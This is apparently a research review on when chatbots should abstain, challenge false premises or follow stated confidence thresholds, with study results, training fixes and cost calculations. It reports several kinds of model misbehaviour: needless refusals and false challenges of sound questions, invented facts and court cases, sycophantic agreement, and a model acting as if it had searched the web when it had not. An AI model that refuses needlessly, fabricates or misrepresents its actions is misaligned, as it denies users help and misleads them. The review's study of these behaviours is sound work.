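When a model is 80% confident, it should answer at any stated threshold below 80% and abstain at any threshold above. At that confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was 46%. The corresponding threshold was 54% for Gemma and 76% for DeepSeek, which looks nearly ideal. These published figures leave out the fitted effect of difficulty, so they apply only to the hardest questions. For a question of average difficulty, the same coefficients give about 62% for Gemma and 96% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then usually answer when it was 80% confident, even at a stated threshold of 90%.

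The models also switched gradually from answering to abstaining. At a fixed level of confidence, the stated threshold had to rise by 46 points to raise Gemma's abstention rate from 20% to 80%. DeepSeek would need a rise of 109 points, which is more than the whole scale. For GPT-4o, each 10-point rise in the threshold improved accuracy on the answered questions by only about 1 point. A stated threshold of 90% therefore makes these models more cautious without making their answers 90% accurate.

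The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. The prompt that worked for the other models had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's weight of 0.66 comes from that prompt, and another paraphrase could give a different weight.

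### The causal test

A model that abstains when its confidence is low could be responding to something else, such as the topic. To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and over another 25 where the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the two averages should reflect confidence rather than accuracy.

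Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference while Gemma processed 500 other questions changed how often it abstained. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without this intervention, 66.5% when shifted towards low confidence, and 7.0% when shifted towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in the abstention option. The difference between the sets could therefore include a signal that directly promotes abstention. Accuracy on the answered questions also changed little, from 54% at the high-confidence extreme to 59% at the low-confidence extreme.

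### Stating payoffs in the prompt

A prompt can describe rewards and penalties and leave the model to work out the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that combined a request for the model's confidence, a list of payoffs, and five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In their main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. An answer with confidence *x* earns 2*x* − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when *x* is above 70%, so a model should answer only above that threshold.

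The I-CALM experiment used PopQA, a set of answerable questions about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them with an ordinary prompt and 56% with I-CALM. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. That is a large improvement, but a model with accurate confidence that followed the payoffs would have gotten less than 30% of its answers wrong.

After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to check whether abstaining had been right. GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. A filter that kept the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better, withholding 66% and 18%, respectively. I-CALM beat that filter on the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

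The models responded less predictably when the prompt only invited them to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and Llama answered almost none. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of the three elements. But stating payoffs isn't reliable in general, since the four leading models described earlier scored below zero.

### Why an earlier training method ignored the target

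Training can reward a model for following the stated threshold. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a target *t* in each prompt and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, the scoring rule from the section on costs. But the trained model behaved almost identically at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in the training algorithm.

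The algorithm samples several replies to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose six of eight replies are right and two are wrong. A wrong reply gets a reward of −1 at a 50% target and −9 at a 90% target. The larger penalty also increases the spread of the rewards, so dividing by that spread exactly cancels the increase in the penalty.

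| Relative score of a wrong reply | Target of 50% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Without dividing, and with all rewards multiplied by 1 − *t* | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The same cancellation occurs in any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions. Groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions carried some information about the target, but they were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the number of replies per question didn't fix the problem.

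He and colleagues made three changes. First, they dropped the division, which restored the difference between targets but let the penalties at high targets dominate training. Second, to counter this, they multiplied all the rewards by a factor that shrinks as the target rises, which doesn't change when answering beats abstaining. But the full factor of 1 − *t* removes the difference again in groups of right and wrong answers, as the last row shows, and a model trained with it from the start barely distinguished the targets. Third, they therefore phased the factor in gradually, so that the model learned to tell targets apart early on and training became more stable later.

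With these changes, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. When it had to answer every question, it was almost as accurate as a model with ordinary training (57.4% against 58.2%).

A larger model with 30 billion parameters came close to its accuracy targets overall but fell far short on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. Its average shortfall was only 0.1 percentage points across all the test questions, compared with 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified. A model that was always wrong would fall short by 45 points.

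The test questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and some lacked the passages needed to answer them. None of the eight test sets was designed to test false premises. If false-premise questions are uncommon, a model that is confidently wrong about them, as it was about obscure facts, could miss most of them and still meet its overall target.

### Risk cues written in words

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *c* for abstaining. Under this scoring, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below *c*. They trained one model with *c* set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The prompt used a different sentence for each value, from an instruction to always attempt an answer up to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

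Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced a model that abstained on everything. Once nearly every reply is an abstention, the rewards hardly differ, and the model has little to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of a right answer) + *c* × log(1 − probability of a wrong answer).

The first term falls without limit as right answers become rare, so training keeps pushing the model to produce some.

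The training used mathematics problems. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious cue reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This result is impressive, but the model still answered too often for its cue. At most 20.9% of attempts were right under the boldest cue, so at most 17.8% were right under the most cautious one. This means that no more than two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were right, whereas a *c* of 0.8 calls for answering only above 80% confidence.

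Arora and colleagues also tested the model on AbstentionBench, which mixes false premises with other reasons to abstain. They measured F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The average F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A standard Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590.

Those scores are less impressive than they look, because about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable and a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled set. The rise in the average also doesn't establish that a cautious cue helps with false premises, since only three of the 20 datasets concern them and the cue's effect varied between datasets. Even where the cue helps, the model can only say "I don't know", not correct the premise.

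### Changing the default with one example

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) changed when a model abstains by training it on a single problem, without giving it a confidence threshold. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the earlier price.

The model received only the problem, while a frozen copy of it also received an instruction to abstain if the given information was insufficient. In each of ten updates, the researchers sampled 32 of the model's replies and adjusted the model so that its next-word probabilities moved closer to the copy's. They gave the model no correct answers and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

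| Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correctly answered the answerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| After training on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

When Li and Gu restored the missing price and repeated the training, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed near its original level, at 45.8%. The improvement therefore depended on the price being missing from the problem.

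If both errors are equally serious, the formula from the previous section implies that adding the instruction improves the overall score once about 1% of questions are unanswerable. Training does better than the instruction only when more than 22% are unanswerable, because it also makes the model abstain on some questions it could have answered. For the larger Qwen3-8B, that figure is 11%.

Most of the unanswerable test questions, like the payphone problem, lacked a necessary fact. A model can detect such a gap from the question alone, but it needs outside knowledge to detect that Mars has no stock symbol. Li and Gu's result may carry over to cases where a model already recognises a false premise and answers anyway, but not to premises the model takes to be true.

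### Why a confidence threshold can miss false premises

Wagner found that confidence in the answer barely distinguishes false-premise questions from sound ones, so the problem would remain even if a model followed a confidence threshold perfectly. Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and a stated threshold makes the model abstain on half of all the questions. If confidence is unrelated to whether the premise is true, the model still answers 65 false-premise questions as asked and withholds answers to 435 sound ones. False-premise questions make up 13% of those it answers, the same share as in the full set.

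As a defence against false premises alone, the threshold is worth using only if missing a false premise does at least 6.7 times as much harm as withholding an answer to a sound question. It may still be worth using for other reasons, because some of the 435 withheld answers would have been wrong. A threshold could help more with invented names, where confidence is a better signal.

### What a developer can control today

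The prompt is often the only one of these controls available for a commercial model. A developer can state a threshold or payoffs, but should tune the stated number rather than assume it guarantees accuracy. Based on the published figures, a developer would have to state a threshold of about 46% to get GPT-4o to switch at 80% confidence on a hard question. The right setting differs between models and wordings, so the developer has to measure it on questions from the deployment, and again whenever the model changes.

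Developers who can train an open model can use the training reward. The method from He and colleagues lets one model serve deployments where errors differ in seriousness, since each deployment can state its own target. To cover false premises, the training data would need questions with false premises and questions with true ones on the same subjects, and the reward would need to favor accurate corrections.

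**An external gate** decides whether to show a model's answer, without changing the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared gates with retraining, using Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 65% and 85%. The basic gate prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true, then calibrated the reply. The improved gate used a separate scorer trained on 8,000 of the model's own answers.

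On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the improved gate showed answers to 30.9% of questions, up from 20.2% with the basic one. The share of shown answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Retraining the model itself gave no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions, compared with the 30,000 that He and colleagues used. On a second set, made of real Google queries, the improved gate still did worse than never answering, so a gate that works on one set of questions needs testing on others.

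All of these questions had known answers, so Terven and colleagues tested only whether a gate catches wrong answers to sound questions. An advantage of a gate for false premises is that it can also use evidence from outside the model's answer, such as search results or the probe score described earlier.

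## What each kind of error costs the user

The decision rule compares the harm from a missed false premise with the harm from a false challenge, so both must be measured on the same scale. But researchers have mostly measured which reply people prefer, how satisfied they are, and whether they change their minds. A developer who treated some of these as measures of harm would never let a chatbot abstain.

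### What people prefer when a premise fails

Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of reply to 100 questions with failed premises. For the question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, the replies were:

- "This question is unanswerable."
- The same sentence, plus the reason that the system could not verify that anyone sells the squirrel.
- The same sentence, plus a random fact from a related Wikipedia article, in this case about the squirrel's length and gliding membrane.
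- The output of a 2020 system that searched all of Wikipedia, in this case a passage about someone who had decided not to sell a gnome on eBay.

Five raters from an internal Google platform saw all six pairings of replies for every question, for a total of 3,000 comparisons. They preferred the reply that named the failed premise to each of the others, and by a wide margin to the bare "unanswerable". One of the other replies included a random fact to test whether people simply like longer replies.

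Those 3,000 comparisons still reflect the preferences of only five people at one company. If the public were evenly split between two replies, five random people would all prefer the same one about one time in 16. Every question also had a failed premise, so the study can't measure how much a needless challenge annoys people. It also didn't include the kind of fluent, invented answer a current chatbot might give. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a system should say which premise failed when it has rightly decided to abstain.

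### Refusals are less popular than wrong answers

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares users' satisfaction with correct answers, fluent wrong answers and refusals. In the study, 599 people in the United States each rated 18 replies to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Some replies were correct, some were invented, and for most participants two or four were refusals. The published differences imply an average satisfaction of about 3.8 out of 5 for correct answers, 3.0 for wrong ones and 1.4 for refusals. Participants could partly tell the wrong answers from the correct ones, since they rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points less accurate.

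A short explanation, such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information", raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused twice in 18 replies. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Refusing didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. But their overall rating of the system, which included whether they intended to use it in future, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

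If a developer put these satisfaction scores into the decision rule, *M*, the harm that abstaining prevents, would be negative, because refusing lowers satisfaction by a further 1.6 points when the model would otherwise give a wrong answer. Under the rule, the system should then never refuse. But users give these ratings seconds after a reply, so the scores leave out what happens when someone acts on it. They measure how annoying a refusal is reasonably well, but measure the harm from a wrong answer poorly.

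People also penalise disagreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 0.78 lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, its final answer was right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version.

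These discussions were about opinions, and the instructions may have made the model colder as well as less agreeable, so a polite factual correction might have a smaller downside for users. Participants also didn't cut their conversations short, averaging 3.6 exchanges per discussion with the accuracy-first version and 3.4 with the ordinary one.

Chat logs suggest that users react somewhat badly to being challenged or refused. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that WildChat users left slightly more often after the chatbot challenged a position they had stated than after it endorsed one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 replies to chatbot answers. The odds that a user disputed the answer rather than accepting it were about twice as high after a refusal as after other answers, and nearly three times as high in conversations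 that began with a search for information. The logs don't show which refusals were justified, or whether anyone stopped using the product months later.

### Correct challenges can fail, and false ones can succeed

A correct challenge prevents harm only if the user takes it in. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply to a student who had mentioned the statement while asking for study resources. Some replies refuted the statement outright, some only hinted at a problem, some mixed hints with praise, and some agreed.

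After indirect hints, about 29% of the English and German speakers' ratings marked the statement as inaccurate. After an outright refutation, the share was 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers. Only replies that agreed first and then hinted reliably corrected the Chinese speakers. Replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the correction, so a short reply would probably work better. Even a correct challenge may not remove all the harm of a false premise, since one that convinces half of users prevents only about half of the harm.

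Users evidently don't contest most false challenges. Among WildChat users who replied to a challenge, Huang found that 19.3% pushed back when a language model rated the challenge correct, and 23.8% when it rated the challenge wrong. The model that detected pushback misses some of it, and a user who doesn't push back may still disagree. Even so, a developer can't estimate the number of false challenges from complaints.

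Some users will believe a model that wrongly challenges a true premise. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0% of cases. A false challenge therefore withholds the answer and may also replace a true belief with a false one, while a refusal that makes no claim about the premise only withholds the answer.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI model choosing puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. With the model's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong choices. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt only to messages about wrong choices, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

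That is a best case, because the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions, and the hedges could do more harm than good. That uncertainty predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Wagner's measurements of models' confidence on the Reddit questions were equally weak predictors, so a chatbot that hedged whenever its confidence was low would probably lead users to doubt many good answers.

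### How often users notice a wrong answer

A missed false premise does little harm if the user spots the mistake, but users may not. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how AI should behave, and 49% asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else. The paper also examined 50 random conversations from the same project, in which people chose between models' replies. Of the 12 replies found to contain factual claims, nine had errors. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

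Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit with other evidence, including from people whose task was to find errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026) report in *Beyond Majority Vote* that annotators checking medical chatbot answers frequently missed errors that a second round of checking confirmed. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

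An assistant can still persuade users who have learned from experience that it is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it persuaded them in 61% of final trials. They had received feedback on its earlier advice, which chatbot users seldom get.

People who ask false-premise questions are probably worse than average at noticing when a model invents facts. Someone who asks why metformin is banned already believes it is banned, so an invented reason will sound right. One user in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample caught a model inventing facts because they were an expert on Italian comics.

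Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed an answer in only 28.7% of their replies, though some of the other users may have checked elsewhere. Expressions of uncertainty raised the odds that a user would ask for evidence or confirmation by only about 10%.

### Documented harm in medicine and law

The 2023 sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, over court opinions that ChatGPT invented, are only partly an example of a missed false premise. A request for cases that support an argument can be sound, and inventing cases in response is then a wrong answer that a premise checker would not catch. The false premise appears only when someone asks for the text of an invented case. Challenging the premise at that point could have limited the damage, and only the damage this would have prevented counts toward *M*.

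In medicine, the patient more often supplies the false premise. In one test question, for example, a patient on insulin asked GPT-5 how to remove a splinter, assuming that home treatment was safe.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 33% to 48% of real conversations about symptoms or existing conditions received a high-risk rating, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. The ratings measure risk, not injury, but they suggest that a developer should assume an error is more harmful when a user asks about their own symptoms than when they ask how a disease spreads, even within the same health service.

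### How the choice of reply changes the costs

Since no experiment has measured all these harms on the same scale, a developer has to estimate them. The table gives estimates for three questions. In the casual one, a user asks why bald people can grow beards. In the second, a patient who takes metformin asks why it is banned. In the third, a lawyer asks for a summary of a named case to cite in court. The "sound" columns are for similar questions whose premises are true.

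All the numbers are illustrative. One point is the annoyance of reading one needless sentence.

| Reply | Casual, false premise | Casual, sound | Medication, false premise | Medication, sound | Legal citation, false premise | Legal citation, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as asked | 6 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Answer with a brief correction | 3 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 250 | 5 |
| Request for clarification | 3 | 3 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
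| Refusal without a reason | 5 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The brief correction prevents half the harm of a false premise, which is close to the share of people who accepted an outright refutation. When the premise of a casual question is true, a mistaken correction does little harm because the user still gets the answer. It does more harm when the premise of a medication question is true. A patient who asks about a real recall and reads that there wasn't one might keep taking the drug.

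A request for clarification, such as "Where did you find this case?", requires an extra exchange with the user but makes no claim that could be wrong. It works best when the user has a source to check. These numbers are the most speculative in the table because none of the experiments above tested clarifying questions.

For the casual question, the ratio of harm prevented to harm caused is (6 − 3)/1, or 3, if the system adds a brief correction, but (6 − 5)/5, or 0.2, if it refuses. Even for one question, the developer therefore has to choose the alternative reply before judging how bad it is to miss a false premise.

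### Which error does more harm overall

One view is that needless challenges do more everyday harm than missed false premises, because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues' results support this when the two errors are equally serious. In 1,000 questions, the detector described earlier catches 104 false premises but also flags 174 sound questions. If the questions are casual and the system refuses every question it flags, it prevents 104 points of harm and causes 870. Frequent refusals may also make users less receptive to justified ones, since explanations stopped helping in Nahar and colleagues' experiment when refusals became more common.

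The opposing view is that rare, severe harms outweigh any amount of annoyance. Nahar and colleagues argue that in clinical or legal settings, an invented answer may do far more harm than leaving a user dissatisfied. With the medication numbers, refusing the same flagged questions prevents 15,600 points of harm and causes 3,480.

For casual questions, the first view is right about refusals but not about every kind of abstention. If the system answers the flagged questions and adds a brief correction instead of refusing, it prevents 312 points of harm and causes 174. The everyday harm from false challenges comes largely from withholding answers, and a developer can avoid much of it by answering anyway.

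For medication questions, the second view depends on the average harm from a missed false premise, which user studies are badly suited to measure. Suppose one missed false premise in 1,000 leads to an injury worth 150,000 points of harm, and each of the others causes 50 points. The average is then about 200, as in the table, and three-quarters of it comes from the injury. More than half of studies in which 599 people each encountered one such error would record no injury and would estimate the average at 50. A developer of a medical chatbot would learn more about the average harm from incident reports and clinicians' estimates than from another round of satisfaction ratings.

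## Setting the threshold for a particular deployment

The decision rule requires the frequency of false premises, the error rates of each available policy and a cost ratio. The developer can get the frequency and the error rates from the chatbot's logs. The cost ratio is still a judgement, but a rough value is often enough.

### Sampling and labelling the questions

The sample should be a random selection of recent questions, each with the conversation that came before it. OpenAI samples ChatGPT traffic this way to measure how often its models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew user messages uniformly and kept the conversation before each one. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. The developer of an assistant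 for reading contracts would need to include conversations with attachments, because most users' questions would be about the attached files.

The definition of a false premise should depend on how the system will respond to one. If the system will challenge the premise instead of answering, annotators should count only questions that have no useful answer as asked. If it will answer and add a correction, they should also count questions that are partly mistaken. This choice appears to explain most of the gap between the 10% and 26% estimates for Reddit. Annotators should pass questions they can't judge to an expert, because discarding these questions probably lowers the estimate. The instructions must then stay the same, or a later change in the measured frequency could reflect a change in the labelling.

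### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Labelling thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so a developer may have a language model, called a judge, label most of them. Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of false-premise questions and a share *f* of sound ones. If the true frequency is π, the share of all questions that it flags is

*p* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*.

Solving for π gives

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

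If the judge catches 85% of false premises, wrongly flags 5% of sound questions and flags 15% of all questions, the true frequency of false premises is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 12.5%. This formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also gave the 13% frequency calculated from a detector's flags in the section on costs.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *s* and *f*. If the judge labels 5,000 questions and the developer has measured its error rates on 100 false-premise and 100 sound questions, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 17%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from having only 100 sound questions. Most traffic is sound, so a small error in *f* greatly changes the expected number of false flags. With 300 sound questions, the interval narrows to between 9% and 16%.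 Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten questions of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

For a single overall frequency, the judge may not be worth the trouble. If annotators labelled 400 random questions and found false premises in 12.5%, the interval would be about 10% to 16% with no judge at all. The judge helps more if it decides which questions the annotators see. Suppose they label 200 of the questions it flagged and 200 of those it didn't. With the error rates above, about 71% of the flagged questions and 2.2% of the others would have a false premise, and the frequency would be

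0.15 × 0.71 + 0.85 × 0.022 = 0.125.

The interval for this estimate is about 10% to 15%. Annotators need to label some unflagged questions too, because all the false premises that the judge missed are in that group.

These intervals assume that each question is independent of the others, which isn't true if a few users ask many of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with reviews of scientific papers. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers were similar. The model caught 87% of similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, which is close to the error rates in the example. To get an interval, the researchers repeatedly drew random sets of whole papers, not single pairs, and recalculated the result each time. A chatbot developer can similarly draw random sets of users and include all the questions from each user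 drawn.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by *s* − *f*, so errors in the measured rates distort the corrected score more when the judge is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against measuring a judge's error rates in one setting and reusing them in another. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison that reused error rates, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

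The same thing could happen when a developer splits the questions by subject. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound questions in general but 10% of sound medical questions, perhaps because it can't verify them. If 12.5% of medical questions have a false premise, the judge will flag 19.4% of all medical questions. Correcting that figure with the general error rates would give an estimate of 18%, and the developer would conclude that patients are unusually misinformed. The developer therefore needs to hand-label some questions from each subject.

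An alternative called PPI++ starts from the frequency of false-premise questions in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of questions in the full set than in the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was weak. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the traffic. PPI++ therefore suits a developer who labelled a random sample of the traffic, while Rogan–Gladen suits one who deliberately collected extra false-premise questions.

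Neither method works well when cases are rare. If 1.6% of questions are about things that don't exist, and the judge in the example wrongly flags 5% of the other questions, it would flag 6.3% of all questions, and most of its flags would be wrong. If the developer had measured that 5% rate as 6%, the estimated share of questions about things that don't exist would fall to 0.4%. If the developer had measured it as 4%, the estimate would rise to 2.8%.

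A judge may also raise few flags because it misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on an AI agent that handles transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one case it reported no defects. Correcting a count of zero can't show what the judge missed, so someone has to read unflagged cases.

### Choosing among three policies

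The developer can now compare policies. Wagner's experiment on Reddit questions supplies error rates for three of them:

- never challenge;
- *routing*, which tells the model to challenge false assumptions only on the questions that a probe finds most suspect (42% of false premises caught, 14% of sound questions challenged);
- a *blanket instruction* to challenge false assumptions in every question (74% caught, 57% challenged).

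Let *R* be the cost ratio, *c* the share of false premises that a policy catches, and *w* the share of sound questions that it wrongly challenges. If one false challenge costs 1 unit, the average cost per question is

π*R*(1 − *c*) + (1 − π)*w*.

Moving to a policy that challenges more is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it adds:

π*R* × (increase in *c*) > (1 − π) × (increase in *w*).

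Dividing both sides by π and by the increase in *c* gives

*R* > [(1 − π) / π] × (increase in *w*) / (increase in *c*).

At a frequency of 13%, the first factor is 6.69. Moving from never challenging to routing increases *w* by 0.14 and *c* by 0.42, so routing does better than never challenging when *R* is above 6.69 × 0.14/0.42, or 2.2. Moving from routing to the blanket instruction increases *w* by 0.43 and *c* by 0.32, so the blanket instruction does better than routing only when *R* is above 6.69 × 0.43/0.32, or 9.0.

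| Frequency of false premises | Routing beats never challenging above | Blanket instruction beats routing above | Challenging every question beats the blanket instruction above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (nonexistence questions) | 20.5 | 83 | 102 |
| 8% | 3.8 | 15 | 19 |
| 13% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 21% | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The 8% and 21% rows are the ends of the interval around the 13% estimate for ChatGPT questions. Because of the sampling error from labelling only 100 questions, the point at which routing becomes worthwhile ranges from 3.8 at 8% to 1.3 at 21%. The row for nonexistence questions assumes that the probe catches them as often as other false premises, which Wagner did not test.

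The last column covers a system that disputes every question. At 13%, the blanket instruction is the best of the four options only if the cost ratio is between 9 and 11. Above 11, disputing every question is best by this calculation, but that chatbot would answer nothing, so the developer needs a milder reply, such as asking where the user read the claim.

The next table shows the harm in 1,000 questions, of which 130 have a false premise.

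| Policy | False premises missed | False challenges | Harm if *R* = 1 | Harm if *R* = 5 | Harm if *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 130 | 0 | 130 | 650 | 1,300 |
| Routing | 75 | 122 | 197 | 499 | 876 |
| Blanket instruction | 34 | 496 | 530 | 665 | 834 |

With the previous section's illustrative figures, answering a casual question and adding a brief correction has a cost ratio of 3, which favours routing. Refusing to answer that question has a ratio of 0.2, which favours never challenging. A brief correction to a medication question has a ratio of 10, which favours the blanket instruction, but by only 5% and with four times as many false challenges as routing. Since that ratio is a guess, most developers would do better with routing.

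### Testing whether the error rates carry over

These error rates come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answering 240 questions from one forum. Because of sampling error alone, the ratio at which routing becomes worthwhile could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.6, even if the frequency were exactly 13%.

The calculation also counts every challenge to a false premise as a success. In Wagner's test, only about 53% of Llama's explicit challenges included a correct explanation. If an incorrect explanation does as much harm as a missed premise, routing is worthwhile only above a ratio of 4.2.

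A stronger model gains less from routing because it already corrects many false premises without special instruction. Llama never explicitly disputed a premise under its ordinary prompt. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, Gemini 3 Flash gave a top-scoring correction to 70% of false-premise questions from the same forum. Suppose a probe caught 42% of the remaining 30% and still caused false challenges on 14% of sound questions. It would prevent about 13 misses per 100 false-premise questions, compared with 42 for Llama, and routing would be worthwhile only above a ratio of 7.4.

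A developer can compare policies by replaying real questions. Williams and colleagues keep a past conversation fixed, have a new model write the next reply, and grade it. A developer could do the same with a set of hand-labelled questions, generating a reply to each question under every policy and counting missed premises and false challenges. Because most questions are sound, the false-challenge rate needs the larger sample. With 500 sound questions, a measured rate of 14% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

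The replay should run in the same software as the live product. Before seeing production results, Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product. Replaying a premise checker without the web search it has in production could easily cause a similar error.

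Replaying ordinary traffic predicted changes in failure rates better than a set of difficult prompts did. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But a developer needs a small live trial to learn what users do after the model challenges a premise, such as rephrasing the question or leaving, because replay can't show this.

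### What developers publish about their own traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would add 10 false cases per 100,000, more than the whole estimate.

The categories OpenAI tracks don't include accepting a false premise. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 of them. The closest are fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty, but a model that sincerely repeats a common myth can accept a false premise without doing either.

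General measures of factual errors don't fill the gap, because a reply can accept a false premise and still contain only true statements, as Google's answer about Snoopy and Abraham Lincoln did. One example of such a measure is OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which shows that 4.8% of replies from the thinking version of GPT-5 had a major incorrect claim, down from 22.0% for the earlier model o3.

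The GPT-5.6 card also reports factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI notes that these conversations are not representative of traffic. They are especially unlikely to reveal false premises that the model missed, because a user who believes the premise has little reason to flag an answer that agrees with it.

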